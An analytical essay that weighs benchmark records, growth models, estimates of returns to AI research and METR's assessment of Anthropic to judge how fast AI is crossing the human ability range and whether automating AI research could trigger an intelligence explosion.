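OpenAI reported in September 2024 that GPT-4o solved an average of fewer than two of the fifteen problems in a contest for strong American school pupils. Its new reasoning model, o1, solved eleven. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported their gold-level Olympiad results in July 2025.

In 2026, few tests were still hard for the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. In 2025, about forty experts and exceptional students, working in teams with internet access, had together solved 35 per cent of a FrontierMath set. They had only four and a half hours and worked on different problems, so the comparison favours the model.

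Problems that no person had solved are a better test of whether AI has passed the top of the human range. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the Riemann archive also proves a more general version of the conjecture, for a family of functions related to primes.

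The Riemann proof does not quite complete AI's crossing of the human range by the standard of chess, where the program plays alone, because Alpöge steered the search. Part of the achievement was also sustaining such a long proof, which Williams notes is probably longer than all the Lean code that people had ever written. A model can be superhuman at producing correct steps without being superhuman at choosing what to prove.

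The length of the crossing depends heavily on the starting point. The Riemann proof came nearly six and a half years after GPT-3 (mid-2020) and a little over two years after o1, the first reasoning model. GPT-3 is too early a start for mathematics, since it made arithmetic mistakes that a schoolchild would not make. But o1 is too late, because a model that solves eleven of those fifteen contest problems is already better than most people. A reasonable compromise is to count from about the end of 2022, which gives four years.

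### Why there is no single crossing date

That starting date comes from General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which placed groups of people on a scale closely related to the ECI by treating each group as another model. On technical and scientific tests, the best models passed the average person in December 2022, skilled people from other fields in February 2024, and experts in the subject in May 2025. If the trend continues, they would reach the level of the very best performers in October 2027, so the whole crossing would take almost five years.

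On this scale, the average person scores 0.55, the expert 2.54 and the top performer 4.53, so the expert is exactly halfway between the other two. That exactness must be partly luck, because most groups had only two to four scores. Still, these results don't look like a chart that puts all humans at the same point.

These dates depend on leaving out eight tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as common-sense questions and visual puzzles. With those tests included, no single scale could order both people and models sensibly, and the average person ranked above the expert. This absurd result arose because ordinary people had mostly taken the easy puzzles, while experts had mostly taken hard science exams.

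The same group's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore estimated four separate skills, three of which have recent data. In late August 2026, it found AI at a different point in the human range on each.

| Skill | Best models, August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Above every human group | Already across |
| Long tasks with tools | About level with skilled generalists | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
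| Abstract puzzles | Above the average person, below experts | Past top performers by mid-2028 |

The human scores are so sparse that four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed human performance at different levels from the other six. In those four runs, AI was about to pass every human group on long tasks but was still below the average person on puzzles. The forecast for puzzles may already be out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

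AI crosses the human range later when judged on whole jobs than on any of these tests. One reader of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's dates objected that the average human is still employable. In the 2025 discussion, commenters thought AI might already be better than the worst therapists and tutors, but doubted that it could replace even the worst workers in many other professions, where people have to be reliable for weeks without supervision. The crossing has hardly begun if it starts only when AI can do everything a weak worker can.

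Defenders of the scenario can still argue that by the time AI overcomes its last serious weakness, it may be far better than people at everything else. It could then go quickly from being worse than a weak employee to being better than the best one. But this would happen only after a long period in which AI was already superhuman at some things.

### The imitation defence

A different defence resembles Byrnes's argument about imitation. One commenter thought that language models had slowed down after reaching a roughly human level because very little text shows how to think like Einstein. An AI that learned in another way might pass that level without slowing down.

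AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing itself, is the best example of AI crossing the human range quickly. In one training run, it went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to above the best in 25 hours. But by then the field had taken more than thirty years to cross that range, and DeepMind already had a program that could beat the champion.

Greenblatt questioned whether language models had slowed down at all. Time horizons grew at least as fast after GPT-4 as before, which is hard to explain if models were running short of clever text to imitate.

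How strongly the record counts against the claim about speed therefore depends on the kind of AI the claim concerns. Suppose general-purpose models had an 80 per cent chance of crossing the human range within a year under that claim, and a 5 per cent chance under the rival view. A slower crossing would then be 95/20, or nearly five, times as probable under the rival view. For Byrnes's brain-like AI, the ratio is again much closer to 1.

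### Ability per tenfold rise in effective compute

Even if AI has crossed the human range slowly so far, it could speed up near the top. In his comments on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold rise in effective compute had been improving language models by about one standard deviation of human ability. In a normal distribution, one standard deviation above the median is the 84th percentile, and two is the 98th. He could easily imagine each tenfold rise bringing four to six standard deviations around human-level general AI, so that AI would pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks.

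*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on various academic exams, with 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each brought a gain of about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics, with probably ten times as much reinforcement learning each time.

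The higher figures come from Go and from brains. AlphaGo Zero's 25 hours suggest nearly four standard deviations per tenfold rise, although Greenblatt notes that Go programs in general took longer than this would predict. One standard deviation of human brain size is about 12 per cent of volume and goes with about 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. Twenty successive increases of 12 per cent multiply volume by about ten, so a tenfold larger brain would gain 20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations. Greenblatt lists several reasons to lower this figure, including that a larger model also needs more training data, and he gives more weight to the AI record. His best guess for AI is about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold rise.

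If W is the width of the human range in standard deviations, s the gain per tenfold rise, and g the number of tenfold rises a year, the crossing takes

T = W / (s × g)

In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median, so W = 5. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year, which makes g about 1.2. His median guess for g in the first year after full automation of AI research is 6.

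| Gain per tenfold rise (s) | Median to best at the recent pace (g = 1.2) | Median to best after automation (g = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.5 years | 8 months |
| 5 | 10 months | 2 months |

Other estimates show how uncertain these inputs are. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that the whole range of human IQ, about six standard deviations, spans nearly two tenfold rises, or roughly three standard deviations per rise. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* finds in one version of its analysis that better algorithms alone cut the computation needed to match an existing model about 44-fold a year. If effective compute has been growing that fast, each tenfold rise has added less ability than Greenblatt thought.

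The 2025–2026 record doesn't show the gain per tenfold rise in effective compute growing to anything like four to six. If it had grown that much while effective compute kept growing as before, overall progress would have been at least three times as fast. The ECI stayed on its trend until mid-2026, then rose at about twice the old pace for five months. More computing power or better research could explain that faster rise just as well as a larger gain per tenfold rise could.

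Mathematics comes closer. At Greenblatt's rate, effective compute would have grown by about 2.6 orders of magnitude between the first reasoning model and the Riemann proof. If o1 started at the median of a large field and the 2026 models match its best member, AI gained five standard deviations, or about two per order of magnitude. But developers concentrated their reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, so compute for those skills probably grew faster than average, and the true gain per order of magnitude may be close to the old figure.

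Greenblatt did not expect the gain to keep increasing at every level of ability. He expected progress around the level of the best people to be slower than his standard-deviation model predicts, then to move towards the steeper curve of the brain comparison once AI was well beyond them. Outside a few fields such as Go and mathematics, AI has not been at or beyond the level of the best people long enough for anyone to measure its progress there.

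## Growth models: why a smooth past fits both an explosion and a fizzle

People did most of the AI research behind the benchmark record, while the feedback scenario is about what happens once AI does that research. Growth models connect the two periods and show that the same smooth past can lead to either an explosion or a slowdown.

Most of these models adapt an economic theory of innovation in which ideas get harder to find. In a simple version, S is the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of computers can do with it. If S doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. E is research effort, which for now means the work of human researchers. Software then improves at the rate

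growth rate of S = E × S^(−b)

A larger workforce speeds up progress, and b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, a team of fixed size progresses half as fast each time software doubles.

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In this model r = 1/b, so if b = 0.5, doubling all the research ever done would double software twice.

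Suppose companies increase research effort at a steady rate n. The growth rate of S then settles at n/b. If software grew faster than that, ideas would get harder to find more quickly than effort increased, and growth would slow. If software grew more slowly, effort would increase more quickly than ideas got harder to find, and growth would speed up. S therefore ends up following a straight line on a logarithmic chart, whatever the value of b.

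### Two worlds with the same past

An explosion world with b = 0.8 and n = 0.8 would have the same chart of past software progress as a fizzle world with b = 1.4 and n = 1.4. In both, software grows at a rate of 1 a year, so it improves 2.7-fold each year and doubles about every eight months. But companies expand research effort 2.2-fold a year in the explosion world and 4.1-fold in the fizzle world, because ideas there get harder to find more quickly.

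Then AI takes over the research. Effort now depends on how many AI researchers the computers can run, so it rises in proportion to S. If S is 1 at the changeover and research starts at its old pace, the growth rate becomes S^(1−b). After t years,

explosion world: S = (1 − 0.2t)^(−5)

fizzle world: S = (1 + 0.4t)^2.5

| Years after the changeover | Explosion world | Old trend | Fizzle world |
|---|---|---|---|
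| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 11 |
| 5 | No finite value | 148 | 16 |

In the explosion world, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly five years. Real software would hit some limit before then, but the model doesn't include one. In the fizzle world, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. Software improves 16-fold in five years, far less than if people had stayed in charge and kept hiring, because their hiring raised effort at a rate of 1.4 a year and software grows at a rate of only 1.

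The straightness of the old line was equally probable in both worlds, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't distinguish them. The ratio of progress to effort can. While growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, which is 1/0.8 = 1.25 in the explosion world and 1/1.4 = 0.71 in the fizzle world. If software has been growing faster than the effort behind it, then effort that grows with software will speed progress up.

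Even after the changeover, it would take a while to tell from the chart whether growth was exploding or fizzling. A year later, progress would be less than two months ahead of the old trend in an explosion and about two months behind it in a fizzle.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress from steady growth. In their version of the model, progress comes in separate ideas that arrive at random, but more often as AI improves. The observer sees every idea and knows their initial rate. Suppose each idea improves software by 10 per cent, r is about 1.4, and software initially doubles every 4.5 months. By their formula, the observer would need to see about 29 ideas to have a 5 per cent chance of error. Software would then be 16 times better, and on average about 11 of the 17 months before the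 explosion would have passed. If each idea improved software by only 1 per cent, the observer would need between six and seven months. Real observers see only model releases and test scores, so they would need longer.

### A fizzle can start with a burst

The worked example probably starts too slowly, because it assumes that AI researchers begin at the pace of the people they replace. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the computers available to one leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

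Suppose the changeover immediately makes research ten times faster. The explosion world then reaches its limit in six months instead of five years. The fizzle world improves 56-fold in the first year, which is four years of progress at the old rate. In the second year it makes about a year and a half of progress by the same measure, and soon afterwards it falls below the old rate.

An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a dangerous burst of progress. The feedback scenario, as people usually describe it, requires only a sharp acceleration.

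Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through a similar case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

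### Estimates on both sides of 1

Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. They relied most on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which gave a median of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They then raised the figure because it left out two kinds of progress. Counting improvements made after a model's main training, which multiply the gains from better training methods, might double r. Counting new abilities, as well as old ones achieved with less compute, might double it again.

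Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, made a new estimate and compared it with other published ones.

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate analysis | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Cost of running and training AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
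| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values both above and below it. A small change in the ratio's numerator or denominator can turn an explosion into a fizzle.

Tadepalli used four measures of how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed level of performance. The measure closest to what the growth model requires uses the falling price of running downloadable models, after subtracting the effect of better chips, and gives a growth rate of 1.17 a year. The fall in computing needed for training gives 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for image recognition. The last measure counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, and gives 0.09. Dividing these rates by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, about 0.86 a year, gives values for r of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10.

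The estimate of r depends just as much on how effort is measured. Tadepalli's average for efficiency growth is 0.92 a year, and dividing it by staff growth at the leading laboratories gives an r of 1.07. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year, and using that growth rate instead would put r above 4. Counting computing for experiments as part of the effort would lower r to 0.8.

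Someone who believes r is well above 1 can expect very fast progress after automation. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r is between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. This assumes that r stays at that level and that nothing else holds research back. Chan and colleagues also accept that the record so far is smooth, describing recent progress as "rapid but largely steady".

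### Tadepalli's two conditions

The models so far treat a better AI as equal to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The alternative model divides research into many tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all. In this model, progress has to be fast enough in two ways.

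Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks people still have to do eventually limit the pace of research. If capability improves without efficiency, the AI workforce doesn't grow, and the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks.

The estimates above can be used for efficiency, but nobody has a full list of AI research tasks on which to measure capability. Tadepalli instead used METR's time horizons and data on how long research-like tasks take people. In the fitted distribution, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed a little under half of that growth to better software.

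The calculated returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the inputs.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both fast enough, so progress explodes | 49 per cent |
| Only capability fast enough | 37 per cent |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7 per cent |
| Neither fast enough | 7 per cent |

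The 49 per cent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence and is not a forecast. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments require. In the model, AI never automates research completely, and superhuman judgement about what to study counts only as greater efficiency.

A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth exploded, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did. To judge whether to expect an explosion or a fizzle, it would therefore help to measure how quickly the cost of running AI at a fixed standard is falling, and how much research that takes.

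Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study a wider loop in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). According to Tadepalli, the paper treats AI as one sector of an economy in which discoveries in each field help the others. Chan and colleagues report that the paper finds fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks stay hard to automate. But there is little evidence about which tasks those will be or how much they would slow research.

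### Faster than exponential, with no vertical asymptote

In the explosion world, progress becomes infinite after five years because the model lets every improvement speed up research immediately. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, shows how much this delay matters. Ord calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time.

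To reach infinity by a fixed date, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into two years, but if the rounds took a year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total time would grow without limit. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, there is no vertical asymptote, however much each round achieves.

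Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round in the explosion world takes three months, and the AI researchers improve only when a round ends. Software is then about 4,100 times better after five years, when it would otherwise have become infinitely better, and about 360,000 times better after six. Li and colleagues also find that any fixed delay prevents the explosion in their models but still allows the growth rate to keep rising.

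Ord considers such growth the normal outcome of a strong feedback loop. As AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter and progress accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress might continue at a steady but very high rate, until software approaches some limit and levels off.

Rising growth rates alone do not show that a vertical asymptote is coming. If a measure of ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would eventually outgrow every exponential but still be finite on every date.

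Ord also shows that measuring r more accurately would not settle whether an explosion will happen, because a vertical asymptote depends on how the loop behaves at every level of ability, including levels nobody has observed. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, but r could fall as software approaches its limits, or the generation time could stop shrinking. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible.

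The asymptote matters less in practice than in mathematics. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year.

### If computing power stays fixed

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Software improved while companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the improvement credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power. A company could add a million AI researchers within days of training a good enough model, but new chips and data centres take years to build.

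Suppose that in the growth model, labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing power for experiments accounts for the other two thirds, roughly computing's share of research spending. If software doubles while the number of experiments stays fixed, research effort is multiplied by the cube root of 2, a rise of only 26 per cent. Progress would then accelerate only if r exceeded 3, and every central estimate in the table above is below 2.

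One reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on such models. If the computing needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, total effort would again rise in proportion to S, and the threshold would return to 1.

But this works only if researchers can predict from small experiments what will happen in large models. If they have to test each idea in a model that fills most of the data centre, greater efficiency improves the model in each test but doesn't let them run more tests. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also expect AI researchers to catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early,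 and work on improvements that need little training. Even so, to allow for fixed hardware, they lowered their estimate of r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

The available data do not settle how well labour can replace computing in AI research. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this on a scale where a value above 1 means that enough extra labour can make up for a lack of computing, and 0 means that labour cannot replace computing at all. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all research computing, and −0.10, or practically 0, when they assumed that research needs experiments at the scale of the largest models.

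Tadepalli's lowest measure of efficiency growth also supports the objection. It comes from a study that retrained older models with and without particular inventions. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. Much past progress may therefore have consisted of finding methods that suited ever larger computers. Researchers with a fixed set of computers could still look for better methods at that scale, but they would no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale.

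But computing power would probably not stay fixed for long. If the computing power available for research doubled every year after the changeover, progress in the fizzle world would settle at a steady 1.7 times the old pace instead of slowing down. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI could also improve chip designs and automate chip production. These feedback loops might together cause an explosion even if software alone could not, but they are slower, especially when they require new factories.

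### Harder ideas and messy research

The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, cites the "complexity brake" in his 2025 essay *State of play of AI progress*. This is Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. But ideas also get harder in the explosion world, where b is 0.8, just not fast enough to cancel the growth of the workforce. Computer hardware has combined harder ideas with high returns for decades. Davidson estimates r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics processors, though Eth and Davidson warn when citing these estimates that they may be too high.

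Lambert's stronger argument is that much of AI research consists of examining data, building intuitions and trying things on a hunch, and that AI trained to raise a score is poorly suited to this work. While developing a model called Tülu 3, for instance, his team found that a small set of examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, not something researchers could have reached by steadily improving a score.

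One reader replied that the feedback scenario already assumes AI that beats people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. That answers the claim that automating only the coding would be too little, but it doesn't establish how long AI will take to learn the rest. If it takes decades, the feedback scenario could be right about what follows automation and still be no help in predicting the near future.

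Only one of Lambert's arguments draws on the smooth record. He writes that abilities in the areas that people measure "aren't accelerating, they're continuing". This is reasonable evidence about the years before automation, but almost no evidence against an explosion afterwards, because past progress would look the same if an explosion were coming. His points about data, intuition and computing power rest on how AI research works, and would be just as strong if past progress had been uneven.

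Smooth growth makes the argument about computing harder to settle. Staff, computing power and software quality have all risen together at fairly steady rates, so the record does not show how much of the progress each input caused. If computing had stalled for two years while hiring continued, researchers could have seen whether software kept improving. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, because estimating r properly requires those figures and only the companies have them.

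## Measurements inside AI companies: has the feedback begun?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let outsiders study some of these figures. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. If so, the feedback loop has started, though a doubling is far short of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic kept most of the evidence secret, and figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind only partly support the conclusion.

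### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

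The main publishable evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only errors in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

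A one-off jump can also look like a change of pace, as it did when Anthropic first charted Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards. The unreleased models that METR added do not fit a jump alone, but they do fit a jump combined with a change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, and got a smaller change of pace.

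| Analysis of Anthropic's index | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos plus a steeper line | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with the steeper line starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

Most of these figures imply a real acceleration, but several are well below 2.

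The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

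METR's reasons for the 80 per cent are mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included measures of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, so readers can check roughly how much the pace changed but not why. METR's judgement still deserves weight, because its staff saw the evidence and were free to publish an unwelcome conclusion. But it is the informed opinion of a majority of the team, not a measurement that others can repeat.

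### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates that the researchers are working about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She reaches this estimate in three steps.

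If training compute grows no faster than before, better software has to provide all of the extra growth in effective compute. Suppose the overall pace rises by a factor a, and training compute used to grow k times as fast as software. Software progress must then speed up by a factor of

m = a + k(a − 1)

If the two used to contribute equally, k is 1, and doubling the overall pace requires software to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

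Her second step accounts for experiments by assuming that research effort equals the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With computing power unchanged, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires labour to be 4 to 9 times as fast. More generally, if labour's exponent is λ, making progress m times as fast requires labour to be m^(1/λ) times as fast.

The third step raises the figure because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. She thinks the labour speed-up may need to be about 10 after several months at the new pace.

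The table changes one assumption at a time in the first two steps.

| Assumptions | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace doubled, software and compute contributed equally, labour's share one half | 3 | 9 |
| Software used to provide four fifths of progress | 2.3 | 5 |
| AI caused 80 per cent of the doubling | 2.6 | 7 |
| Overall pace rose only 1.4-fold | 1.8 | 3 |
| Labour's share is two thirds | 3 | 5 |
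| Labour's share is one third | 3 | 27 |

There is some evidence for the second row. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, publishes records of the company's training progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, reports Kaplan's view that most of the recent gains in ability came from better algorithms. It also reports a colleague's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than five times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. If software was already providing most of the progress, software progress did not have to speed up much more than overall progress did.

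Labour's share is a much larger source of uncertainty, and nobody has measured it well. If extra labour could not replace computing power at all, faster researchers could not have doubled the pace while computing power grew as before. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, such a strict computing bottleneck is unlikely, at least at this speed. METR's statement about computing power covered only the growth of training compute, though, so a faster rise in computing power for experiments could explain part of the gain.

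The growth model with b = 0.8, the explosion world, can test Cotra's third step. Suppose software used to grow at a rate of 1 a year and now improves 2.5 times as fast, and labour's share is one half. The required labour speed-up starts at 2.5² = 6.3. After t years it is

6.3 × e^(2.4t)

That is an 11-fold speedup after three months, close to Cotra's figure, but a 69-fold speedup after a full year. Hardly anyone thinks AI makes Anthropic's researchers 69 times faster. So if those inputs are roughly right, AI cannot have caused the whole doubling since October 2025. Either AI's share was small at first, as METR also thinks, or the doubling is an overestimate.

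Cotra points out that staff at Anthropic report an approximately 12-fold speed-up, but that figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The agreement between 10 and 12 is therefore weak evidence.

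Anthropic's code output supports a more cautious estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in a note that others at METR disagree with, calculates that this makes researchers more than twice as productive, if a line of code is worth as much as before. The calculation depends on how well coding can replace other work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each project still needed as much of everything else, even instant coding could at most double output. An eightfold rise means that people are doing less of the other work per line of code, or that the extra code is worth less. One reply to Kwa described the second possibility, in which people test product ideas more quickly but find good ones about as often as before.

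A labour speed-up of 3 to 10 times seems a fair summary. Even a threefold speed-up would be remarkable, because Cotra means that everyone would think, read and work three times as fast. Hiring more people cannot easily achieve this, since ten people seldom finish a project in a tenth of the time one person needs.

### A late arrival of reasoning models

The blogger nostalgebraist instead suggests that Anthropic is now getting the speed-up that reasoning models brought to OpenAI in 2024. If so, the break after October 2025 is Anthropic catching up, and AI doing AI research may have contributed little to it.

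This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, and why Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was rather slow. The AECI scores that 机器之心 lists also show that Anthropic had fallen behind OpenAI and had some catching up to do. In mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 127. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 149, while Anthropic's latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was at 140.5.

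Catching up may explain much of the early acceleration, but it is a poor explanation for progress that stays fast after the gap has closed. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on the same index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic has gone from 8.5 points behind to 3 ahead, although it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's only as customers get them. On Epoch AI's index, the two models roughly tie.

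OpenAI gained 22 AECI points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, a rate of 24 a year, and then about 17 a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's trend for Anthropic since October 2025 is about 29 points a year. If nostalgebraist is right that this is a delayed reasoning boom, OpenAI's history suggests that Anthropic's pace should slow to something like 17 points a year during 2027. If AI labour is the cause, the pace should hold or keep rising as the models improve.

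Pretraining loss gives a second test. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it has had any reinforcement learning. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of text that actually comes next, the loss over N pieces is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Reasoning training happens later, so it can raise a model's abilities without changing the loss. At OpenAI, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, while their AECI scores rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149. The same happened at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on the company's own test text.

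Since then Anthropic's loss has fallen to 0.250 for Mythos Preview and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. So the company also improved its pretraining, and reasoning training cannot explain all of its progress. But among released models, the improvement has not accelerated. Loss fell by about 0.025 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, and by 0.022 a year from there to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225, which makes the recent fall look about twice as steep, but this exaggerates the change because it compares one model's release date with another's internal date. The public loss figures therefore count against a pure reasoning boom but do not show that AI has sped up pretraining.

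The best evidence would be a breakdown of the gains. If they came from more reinforcement learning, they should track the computing power used for it and slow down once its share of training compute stops rising. dprkay thinks that share may already be too high to double again. If AI labour is responsible, companies should be finding more improvements per year at a fixed amount of computing power. METR saw figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each, but could not publish them. One Anthropic researcher told METR which explanation of the acceleration they favoured, but the published version replaces it with "[redacted non-AI factor]".

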